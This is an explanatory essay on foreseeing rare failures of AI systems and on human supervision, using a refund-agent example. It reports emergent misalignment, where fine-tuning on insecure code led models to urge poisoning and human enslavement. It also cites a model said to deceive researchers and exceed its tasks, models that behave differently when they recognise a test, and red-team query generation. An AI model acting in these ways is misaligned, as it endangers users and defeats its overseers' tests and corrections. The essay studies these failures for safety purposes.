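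*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software semi-random inputs to try to make it crash. Böhme borrowed the approach from ecologists, who use it to estimate what share of a rainforest's insects belong to species they have not yet caught. In his main example, a species is a distinct path through a program that reads image files. After twelve hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had followed 447 paths exactly once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives an estimated chance of about seven in a million that the next input would reveal a new path. After a day, the estimated chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

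The fuzzer found no crashes. Any crash would have counted as a new species, so the chance that the next input would produce a new species was also an upper limit on the chance that it would cause a crash. Software testers had long lacked a way to quantify the remaining risk after a search that found nothing. The limit covers only inputs that this fuzzer could generate, so an attacker with a different method might find a crash on the first try.

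Good–Turing also assumes that the samples are independent and come from a fixed distribution. A fuzzer violates this assumption by design, because it builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new parts of the program. Ten minutes into one run, a related formula predicted that the share of the program's statements tested would rise from 70.5 to 71.7 percent in the next five minutes, but it rose to 83.3 percent. Böhme's other forecasts were mostly close, and he found that the estimates improved as testing continued.

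Incident logs violate the assumption too. If 100 of the shop's 200 incidents came from one bad afternoon with the courier's tracking feed, they count as 100 sightings of a single kind of incident. Without that afternoon, the estimate is 30 in 100, or 30 percent, which is a better guide to an ordinary week.

With so few incidents, the estimate is also rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper about invented facts, cites a bound on the method's error. For 200 independent samples, the bound guarantees with 95 percent confidence only that the true chance is within about 36 percentage points of the estimate, so the shop's 15 percent could be anything from 0 to 51 percent. The bound covers even the least favorable distributions, and the usual error is much smaller. With 10,000 incidents, the margin falls to about 5 points.

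The result also depends on how finely people sort the incidents. If the shop files every wrong payment under "refund error", it will have few kinds of incident and hardly any that occur only once, but nearly every incident will be unique if it separates them by product, courier and card. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this with data from wearable motion sensors. Sorting 1,533 recordings by activity alone gave 14 states. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78, so each state had fewer examples.

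Pal and colleagues estimate that, with a still finer division of states, about 95 percent of real use falls in states with fewer than five examples. They found about the same share in the records of 275 hospital admissions and take the match as a sign that the problem is general. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because they chose how finely to divide the states in both cases. A company can also make its coverage look good or bad by changing its categories, so it should settle them before it counts.

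### The tested system keeps changing

All these calculations describe the system that people tested. Vinay lists several ways an application built on a language model can drift from that system. Its inputs and the tools it calls change, and a new version of the model can disrupt behaviour that used to be stable. Cost-saving measures, such as switching to a weaker model at busy times, can also reduce accuracy without triggering an alert.

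A change in the customers can make earlier test results unreliable, even if the software stays the same. Suppose 100 of the shop's 100,000 clean test conversations were in Welsh. By the 3/n rule, the agent could still be failing in 3 percent of Welsh conversations, which hardly matters while one customer in a thousand writes in Welsh. If the shop opens a branch in Wales and the share rises to 20 percent, the upper limit on the overall failure rate rises to about 0.6 percent, 200 times the original limit. Customers also learn, and testers cannot sample a trick that users of the bargain-hunting forum have not yet invented.

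A repair also changes the program, so a bad one can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse than the original that fault could be. Littlewood and Strigini point out that most methods for predicting reliability assume that every repair works. The only way they see to regain confidence is to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble.

The refund agent never runs unchanged for long, because the tuning program may replace its instructions every week. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a version that has run for a week without failure has an even chance of running another week without failure, and by then it may have been replaced. Evidence about earlier versions is still of some use if the new one is similar. But nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and changing a single sentence in an agent's instructions might affect every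 conversation.

Butler and Finelli assumed a constant chance of failure for each input. They wrote that if this chance varied over time, testers would need even more trials, because they would have to measure it separately at each point.

### Training on bad code

In late 2024 and early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI came across a failure that was neither especially rare nor hard to trigger. They had fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o, by training them further on a small set of examples. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the set held 6,000 requests for computer code, each followed by an answer with a security flaw. Nothing in the set labelled the code as insecure.

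The model wrote insecure code, as expected. It also said that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was fed up with her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. The fine-tuned models gave clearly malicious answers 20 percent of the time on a selection of harmless questions and 5.9 percent of the time on a larger set. An ordinary GPT-4o almost never did this. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

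Betley called the finding "totally accidental". The team had been studying whether models can describe their own tendencies, and asked this one to rate the security of its code. It gave itself 15 out of 100, and then 40 when they asked about its alignment. They started asking it about humans, boredom and husbands only after that.

The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes two control experiments. A model fine-tuned on secure answers to the same requests showed no misalignment, and neither did one trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. The second result is especially odd to a tester, because a few words in the request determined whether the same flawed code affected the model's answers on other subjects.

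Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be. The researchers rated the actual results "highly surprising", especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Asking beforehand gives better evidence than asking afterwards, when most people would remember having suspected something. The ratings may still understate how hard the results were to foresee, since the researchers did not have to think of the possibilities themselves.

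The Decoder gives no figures for the survey, so it is unclear how many researchers took part or how far they agreed. The result was also not chosen at random, since laboratories run thousands of experiments and the surprising ones tend to become famous. The survey shows that experts can fail badly to anticipate how training will generalise, but not how often they do.

### Explanations that came later

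Researchers now have several explanations. In June 2025, OpenAI proposed that a model learns many personalities from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad code or bad medical advice strengthens an immoral one. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes another proposal, in which strengthening one feature can strengthen its neighbours because models store features in overlapping form.

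Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment was predictable. They measured how far 822 prompts were from the fine-tuning examples in the model's internal representation before fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was to the examples, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Averaged over twelve combinations of model and training data, the correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. When they rewrote the training examples as code instead of advice, or the other way round, misalignment fell by about half. They doubt the personality account, because prompting a model to play an evil character did not produce the same pattern. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning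 could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

These predictions are impressive, but they depend on knowing what to predict. Li and colleagues could rank prompts by malice because Betley's team had already found malicious answers. Li and colleagues also chose prompts that could plausibly get a malicious answer, averaged them in groups of up to 20, and reported whichever layer of the model gave the best result, though the pattern appeared in many layers. In 2024, someone with the same tools could have measured the distances but would have had no reason to connect them with malicious answers.

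The effect is also less general than it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It usually appeared late in fine-tuning. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had learned 93 percent of the coding task after 8 of 40 steps, and its answers to other questions were still normal. In five of the seven runs that went wrong, stopping early would have avoided the problem and kept at least 90 percent of what the model had learned. They call the effect an avoidable product of training too long.

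That helps with prevention, but the link with model size makes the failure harder to foresee. A careful company might try its fine-tuning on a small model first because that is cheaper. In Betley's experiments, GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment unless the researchers asked it for code, so a company testing on that model could easily have missed the problem.

Other details seem to matter more than expected. In the experiments for *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but much of the effect depended on the length of the answers in the training data. Even a real correction can be incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after further training on 10,000 harmless examples, a misaligned GPT-4o passed the standard tests but still occasionally gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the insecure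 code.

### What hindsight hides

After an accident, people know which facts mattered, so the connection between them is easy to see. A reader of Cloudflare's report on its November 2025 outage can see in ten minutes how the new database permissions and the limit of 200 features were connected. Suppose Cloudflare's engineers had listed 1,000 facts about their systems before the outage, including those two. The list would contain 499,500 pairs of facts, and one engineer would need about 40 working years to check them all at ten minutes a pair.

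That doesn't excuse the whole outage, since one test with an oversized file would have exposed the crash. Some famous disasters had equally simple triggers. Kuhn and colleagues mention the Ariane 5 rocket, whose software failed because its horizontal velocity was higher than Ariane 4's, and the warship USS Yorktown, which lost its network after somebody entered a zero in a database. Testers could probably have caught both by trying unusual values one at a time. The flattering version of GPT-4o is a similar case, since OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk but had no launch test for it. People didn't look for these failures, though they could have found all of them with reasonable effort.

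People may be able to describe a failure that occurs in one conversation in a billion, but they cannot practically run enough random trials to find it or rule it out. A better search method might reduce the number of trials needed.

Experts did not expect emergent misalignment. A handful of harmless questions exposed it, but before 2025 a company that had fine-tuned a model to write code would have had little reason to ask the model about its wishes.

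Some failures are strictly impossible to foresee because they depend on facts that don't exist yet. If a shop tests its automated system in March, the test can't include a model update that its supplier will write in June, or a pricing program that a rival has not yet bought. The shop can at most expect some change and limit the harm it could do.

Since these cases look alike afterwards, investigators need a fairer standard than whether the failure now seems obvious. They could ask whether a search the team could realistically have run, planned with only what it knew at the time, would have found the failure. The shop could try this on its own incidents. Before telling a new engineer about the saucepans that never existed, the managers could show her the system as it stood the day before the incident and ask what she would test.

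## Methods for finding failure modes before release

The new engineer could use existing methods rather than rely on inspiration. Safety engineers have several for working out on paper how a system might fail, and AI companies have others that involve running the model and watching what it does.

### Starting from the parts or from the accident

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through the parts of a system or the steps of a process, lists the ways each could fail, and works out the causes and effects. For the kitchen shop's tracking feed, one entry might be "marks delivered parcels as lost", with the effect that the refund agent pays claims it should refuse. The team usually scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number.

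FMEA covers failures of single parts thoroughly but is weak on accidents in which every part works. Leveson and Thomas describe how rental cars once brought ferries in coastal Washington state to a standstill. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as cars do on a ferry. An FMEA of the device would probably have included its failure to stop a thief but missed the ferry problem, because there the device worked as designed.

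Multiplying the scores is also doubtful. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) points out that the scores are only rankings. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) gives an example from a British radiotherapy centre. Calling the wrong patient for treatment scored 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 and ranked 31st out of 36 failure modes. Positioning a patient less than 5 millimetres off scored 4 × 9 × 7 = 252 and ranked fourth. The paper recommends keeping the three scores separate and ranking by severity first.

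Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction. Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. Analysts put an accident at the top of a diagram and work down through its possible causes, joining them with "and" or "or", until they reach events they don't need to break down further. Suppose the accident is the shop paying more than £500 in false refunds in an hour. For this to happen, the agent has to approve false claims and the cap has to fail. The agent might approve them because the policy file is out of date, because the tracking feed is wrong, or because the tuning program has kept bad instructions.

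The tree gives the smallest combinations of events that cause the accident. Here there are three pairs, and each includes the failure of the cap, so the shop can see how much it depends on one piece of software. An FMEA could easily miss this because it takes failures one at a time. But somebody has to name the accident before drawing its tree, and a tree for overpayment would not include the injury to the customer who burned her arm.

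### STPA on the refund agent

Leveson's own method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), looks for unsafe commands, whether or not anything has broken.

The first of its four steps is to list losses and hazards. Analysts ask what everyone with a stake in the system values, and then turn each answer into a loss. The shop could lose money, and its customers could lose money it owes them or suffer injuries. Leveson and Thomas put death and injury at the top of their sample list, so a team that used it would probably think of burns even if the managers had considered only money. The shop might choose four hazards:

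- it is paying out money it does not owe
- it is withholding money it owes
- it is selling goods it does not have
- it is selling goods that it has reason to think are dangerous

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands whom and what information comes back. The manager chooses the score for the tuning program, which sets the agent's instructions, and the agent sends payment commands to the payment software. The website offers saucepans for sale according to the stock program's count. As feedback, the manager sees complaints closed per hour, the agent receives order records and tracking updates, and the stock program receives notice of each refund.

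In the third step, they ask how each command could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four ways this can happen. The last column of the table shows limits the shop might adopt as a result.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The manager does not withdraw a saucepan whose handle comes off | The agent must send any report of an injury to a person before it closes the complaint |
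| Somebody gives it when it is dangerous | The agent refunds a parcel that arrived safely | The payment software must reject "lost parcel" refunds if the courier has a signature |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent pays £300 before a supervisor has agreed | The payment software must hold refunds above £100 until it receives the approval |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The website keeps a saucepan on sale after the last one has gone | Only a scan at the warehouse can add a saucepan to the stock |

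The last kind applies only to commands that continue for some time, such as a listing on a website. A single payment can come at the wrong moment, but it cannot last too long.

The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe command could come about. The website might keep the saucepan on sale because the stock count is too high, and the count might be too high because the stock program treats every refund as a return. This is the loop in which the shop keeps selling a saucepan that the courier has lost. An FMEA team could miss it, since each program meets its specification. An STPA team would ask how the website could have the wrong count, but would find the answer only if someone present knew how the stock program handles refunds.

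STPA would probably miss an interaction inside the model. Suppose the shop fine-tunes its agent on code so it can search the order database, and some of that code has security flaws. In Betley's experiments, similar training led models to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects, so the agent might start telling customers to do dangerous things with hot oil. The diagram shows the agent as one box, and nothing in it connects database code with cooking advice. The analysts might still list "the agent gives dangerous advice" as an unsafe action and add a filter, which would help whatever the cause. But they would have no particular reason to check the agent's cooking advice after training it on code.

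### Which method finds more

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes of accidents that the older methods found, plus many more, and took much less time and money. But the method is their own, and studies by other researchers are less favourable.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, gave 21 students three systems to analyse: a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning. Each of three groups of seven used STPA, FMEA and fault trees, each on a different system, and wrote down the safety requirements it found for the software. On average, STPA produced 44 percent of the requirements, FMEA 33 percent and fault trees 23 percent. STPA took longest, at 116 minutes against 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees, but it produced slightly more requirements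 per minute than FMEA.

Those three percentages add up to 100, so either no two methods found the same requirement, which is unlikely, or the researchers counted shared requirements more than once. The figures show that STPA produced the longest lists, but they don't show that it found 44 percent of the requirements that could be found. Each method also had only three sessions, all with beginners.

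*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) found that the two methods performed about equally well on a car's automatic braking system. The researchers carried out an FMEA, the older method, and compared it with their earlier STPA of the same system. STPA had found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21. Half of STPA's hazards had no match in the FMEA, and eight of FMEA's had no match in the STPA. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for late or missing signals. The study covered only one system, and the researchers had to decide for themselves which hazards matched.

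### How many real incidents were on the list

Comparing a hazard analysis with reported incidents is a more useful test of it. Gilmore and Rowbottom's team of seven spent about 30 hours on their FMEA of lung radiotherapy. They compared its 36 failure modes with 38 incidents that staff had reported over two years, and 13 of the incidents matched none of the failure modes. They cite a similar study by Yang and colleagues, in which an FMEA missed 13 of 33 incidents. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams analyse the use of two antibiotics, and the teams missed 9 of 22 reported incidents. Altogether, the analyses missed 35 of 93 incidents, or about 38 percent.

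Real foresight is probably worse than that, because the incidents in Shebl and colleagues' study happened before the teams met, and team members could have remembered some of them. Gilmore based the first version of his list partly on old risk assessments, and it is unclear from the paper whether the team finished the list before the incidents occurred. A proper test would freeze the list on the day of release and compare it with the incidents reported over the next few years. Voluntary reports also leave out incidents that people didn't notice or chose not to report, so the true share is even harder to estimate.

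The teams were worst at thinking of things that people fail to do. Seven of the nine incidents that the antibiotic teams missed were doses that nobody gave, the most common kind of incident in the hospitals' records. Gilmore and Rowbottom's 13 included six delays and two scans that nobody took, and they write that their discussions had focused on wrong actions. STPA's questions about missing and late commands address these omissions and delays, and an FMEA team could use them with almost no extra work.

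In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) estimated how many risks two methods had missed between them. Two matched groups of five people analysed the same London service for patients on blood-thinning drugs. One group used a healthcare version of FMEA and found 72 risks in six hours. The other used a quicker method, in which a facilitator asks "what if?" at each step, and found 61 in two hours. Each group found fewer than half of the risks that the other found.

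The estimate comes from a method that ecologists use to count animals. Counting partial matches as half, FMEA found 37 percent of the risks on the other list. If it found the same share of all risks, the total would be 72 / 0.37, or about 195, and a slightly more careful formula gives 190. The two lists together contained about 110 different risks, which leaves about 80 that neither group found. The calculation assumes that all risks are equally easy to find. If some are easier than others, both groups will tend to find those, and the true total will be higher.

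Both groups also worked from a diagram that covered only what the clinic controlled. Earlier incident investigations had found that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services, but both lists largely omitted them. The shop would make the same mistake if it left the courier's website out of its analysis, because agents from twenty shops can together overload that site.

All of this is thin evidence for choosing between methods. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covers 62 studies, of which 48 used FMEA and only 12 used two methods. None of the comparisons described here involved a language model. They are still a good reason not to rely on one list from one team. The shop should use at least two methods and add to its list after each incident. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback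 loops* describes a trial of such updates, in which safety officers used staff reports of new problems to revise the FMEA.

### Red teams and trial runs

Analysis on paper can show that the agent might pay a false claim, but someone has to run the agent to find out whether it does. In red teaming, people or other AI models try to provoke failures. A tester might pose as a customer and tell the agent that a supervisor has already approved a £300 refund. If the agent pays even once, the test has proved that the failure is possible, which a month of ordinary complaints might not. The test does not show how often real customers will cause the failure, and a red team that finds nothing may not have thought of the right attack.

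Models can make many more attempts than people can. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries designed to extract instructions for making a dangerous substance. But the search is still narrow, because all the queries are versions of one request that the researchers have to choose.

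Trial runs use realistic traffic instead. The shop could give the agent last month's complaints, with payments turned off, and compare its decisions with the supervisors'. This would reveal common failures and their approximate rates. The replay works less well after the first message, because the customer's second message was a reply to a supervisor, and the agent may have said something different. A small live trial solves that problem but exposes real customers to the agent's failures. By the 3/n rule, both kinds of trial are too small to rule out rare failures.

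### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues learn more from a test that found no failures by measuring how close each query came to causing one. A model's answers to the same query vary, so every query has some probability of producing the harmful behaviour, even if it is tiny. A few queries have a much higher probability than the rest, and most of the risk often comes from them. A larger deployment will include queries with even higher probabilities, and the method predicts how high the highest will be.

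The researchers convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Statistical theory suggests that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly at high scores. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

This means that each tenfold increase in queries divides the logarithm of the worst query's probability of producing the behaviour by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing it and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has halved, so it should halve again with every further tenfold increase.

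| Number of queries | Chance that the worst one produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 million | about 1 in 3 |

Testers who ran each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures, but they could predict serious trouble at 100,000 queries from the pattern in their data.

A 1 in 100 million chance is too small to measure by repeating a query. But a language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, so researchers can work out its chance of giving one exact answer without ever seeing it do so. Jones and colleagues used this method for most of their experiments. It doesn't count answers that give the same harmful information in different words, so it is only a proxy for the risk that the model will reveal that information.

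The researchers tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions, which had been trained only to predict text. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how risky the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72 percent of the time. That share was 86 percent when they used 900 queries to forecast misuse at 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

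Some forecasts, however, were far off. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. If 72 percent of the forecasts were off by at most one power of ten, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. A company could reasonably delay a release because of a worrying forecast, but a reassuring one is much weaker evidence that the release is safe.

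The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt. This assumption would fail for the shop once users of a bargain-hunting forum found a phrase that worked. And testers have to know which behaviour to measure, so the method would not have helped anyone foresee emergent misalignment.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

Tests before release sometimes stop a bad model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried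 to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

OpenAI acted on what its tests found, although it had a commercial reason to release the model, since Gangwar reports that people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In 2025, the company had overruled its uneasy testers and launched the flattering version of GPT-4o.

The reports give no rate for GPT-6.1 Astra's misbehaviour, but they describe general tendencies, which are the easiest failures to catch. If a model exceeds its instructions in one run in 100, then 300 independent runs have about a 95 percent chance of revealing it. The decision is therefore good evidence that tests can catch frequent misbehaviour, but weak evidence that they can catch failures that occur once in a million conversations.

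### When a model can tell it is being tested

Red teaming, trial runs and Jones and colleagues' forecasts all assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use, which may not be true if the model can recognise a test. Suppose the refund agent pays false claims in 1 percent of real conversations, but recognises 90 percent of tests and handles those perfectly. The failure rate in tests will be 0.1 percent. Running ten times as many tests would make that figure more precise but no closer to the real rate.

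Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that treats its surroundings as a simulation may do things it would refuse to do to real people. This can be dangerous when the surroundings are real, as they were when Claude models broke into companies' systems during Anthropic's security tests.

A model can recognise a test only if something in it differs from real use, such as a customer with no order history or a company with an implausible name. Testers can therefore replay real conversations, or run the same test with and without a suspected clue and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, their earlier results are unreliable. If it doesn't, the model may still be responding to a different clue.

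FMEA, fault trees and STPA avoid this problem because they don't depend on the model's answers. An STPA team would list "the agent refunds a parcel that arrived safely" even if the agent had never done it in a test. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping such entries even when a safeguard already exists. If the payment software rejects those refunds, the shop has some protection against an agent that behaves well only in tests.

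## Human supervision as a curb

Payment software can reject a refund only if somebody has already written a rule against it. The kitchen shop relies on its two supervisors for everything else. Suppose the agent is about to pay £300 to a customer who has already been refunded. A supervisor will stop the payment only if she notices it, understands that it is wrong, has time to step in, and is both authorised and willing to refuse it.

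All five conditions have to hold at once. If each holds 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, she will stop 59 percent of bad payments (0.9⁵). If she has time for only one payment in ten, the figure falls below 7 percent. Even if the other four conditions always held, she would then stop only 10 percent.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits tends to undermine the people who supervise it. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can and leave operators the tasks nobody knew how to automate. Operators then have to take over when something has gone wrong, when the work needs more skill than usual. But skill fades without practice, and automation has removed the routine work that gave them practice.

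Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills that staff had gained by running them by hand. The shop could have the same problem. A supervisor who answered complaints herself for ten years can probably recognise an odd one. Her successor may see only the claims that the agent passes on, and so never learn what an ordinary one looks like.

Operators also need time to work out what is going on. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly must act on much less information.

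Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm therefore has to monitor the automation, and somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some managers made operators keep a written log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

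Bainbridge considered it a more serious irony that a firm installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. If the computer considers more factors, and does so faster, the operator can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task", which is too strong for jobs where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A supervisor can look up a courier's signature without knowing how the agent decided that a parcel was lost. She would find it harder to check the agent's conclusion, drawn from forty messages, that a customer is lying.

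In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026) worries about a modern version of the same arrangement, a proposal that AI agents should deal with software failures first and call a person only when they are stuck. Hochstein expects that the agents will one day try to repair a fault they cannot handle and make it worse. The people called in will then have to understand both the original fault and the failed repairs, perhaps while the agents are still making changes. This is a prediction, but it follows from giving people only the cases that the automation has already failed to handle.

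### Taking advice from a machine

Researchers have often tested supervision by showing people an AI system's suggestion and letting them make the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

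It mattered a great deal which was better. One team used the same method and an equally accurate AI system for different tasks, including these two:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who overruled the AI system introduced four more errors than they corrected per hundred hotel reviews, but corrected 17 more than they introduced per hundred birds. Across all the experiments, people and AI together performed 0.46 standard deviations better than the person alone when the person was the better of the two, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. Others rely on it too much, accepting its suggestions without looking further, or too little,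 ignoring it because they dislike automation.

As AI models improve, more jobs will resemble the hotel reviews, and routine human approval could make the average decision worse. But average accuracy is a poor measure of a curb. Suppose that in every thousand claims, a supervisor wrongly refuses 40 honest refunds of £40 and stops one mistaken refund of £5,000. The shop can still pay the £1,600 she wrongly withheld, but it might never have recovered the £5,000. If an experiment counted every decision equally, her supervision would appear to have made things worse.

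The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In a typical study, people judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions in which people did find out, and results there tended to be better, though the evidence was weak.

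The difference was clearer when the AI system explained its suggestions. With explanations but no feedback, the person and the AI system together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did about 0.30 better, although that figure is uncertain. None of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them could explain the gap. Still, the result fits Bainbridge's view that operators' knowledge develops only through use and feedback. The shop could act on it with little effort by telling its supervisors each month which of the claims they approved turned out to be false.

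### Approving an agent's commands

Programmers who use AI agents have given many more approvals than any laboratory could collect. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for approval before each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests. A careful user would also approve 97 percent if only the other 3 percent were bad, so the figure alone is little evidence of how carefully users reviewed the requests.

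In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks. Partway through each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a model reviews each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

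The testers would have added very little to the automated check. They refused only six commands that it allowed, and approved 800 that it blocked. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0 percent with the check alone to 89.6 percent.

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the figures when it made the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose, though they knew someone was evaluating them. The decline during sessions looks like fatigue, but part of it could arise because people who click quickly get through more requests. Even if programmers protecting their own files caught four times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss nearly half.

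Users seem to supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to more than 40 percent by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of its stretches of work, compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic infers that they had moved from approving every step to stepping in when something went wrong. That is plausible, but many interruptions had little to do with danger. In 32 percent of cases, the user wanted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

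*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so supervisors may have less information to act on in future.

### More work than people can review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that another developer normally reviews before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

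Output per developer roughly doubled. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

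The total number of changes had tripled and the share with no human review had risen from 11 to 32 percent, so the number of unreviewed changes grew roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved about twice as many as before. Each person did about as much careful reviewing as ever, but it was spread over far more code.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This suggests that automated review was an adequate substitute for human review, or that human reviewers had not been catching many serious faults. But He and colleagues warn that many defects never lead to a reversal, and that their evidence rules out only a sudden drop in quality.

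AI-written code may also take more effort to review. At this company, it took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to merge, though it did not go through more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

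Supervisors who can cope with an average day may still be overwhelmed if many requests arrive at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put traffic lights out of action across much of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. The cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as one where everybody has to stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that crossing is safe. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the requests for confirmation built up, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually suspended the service.

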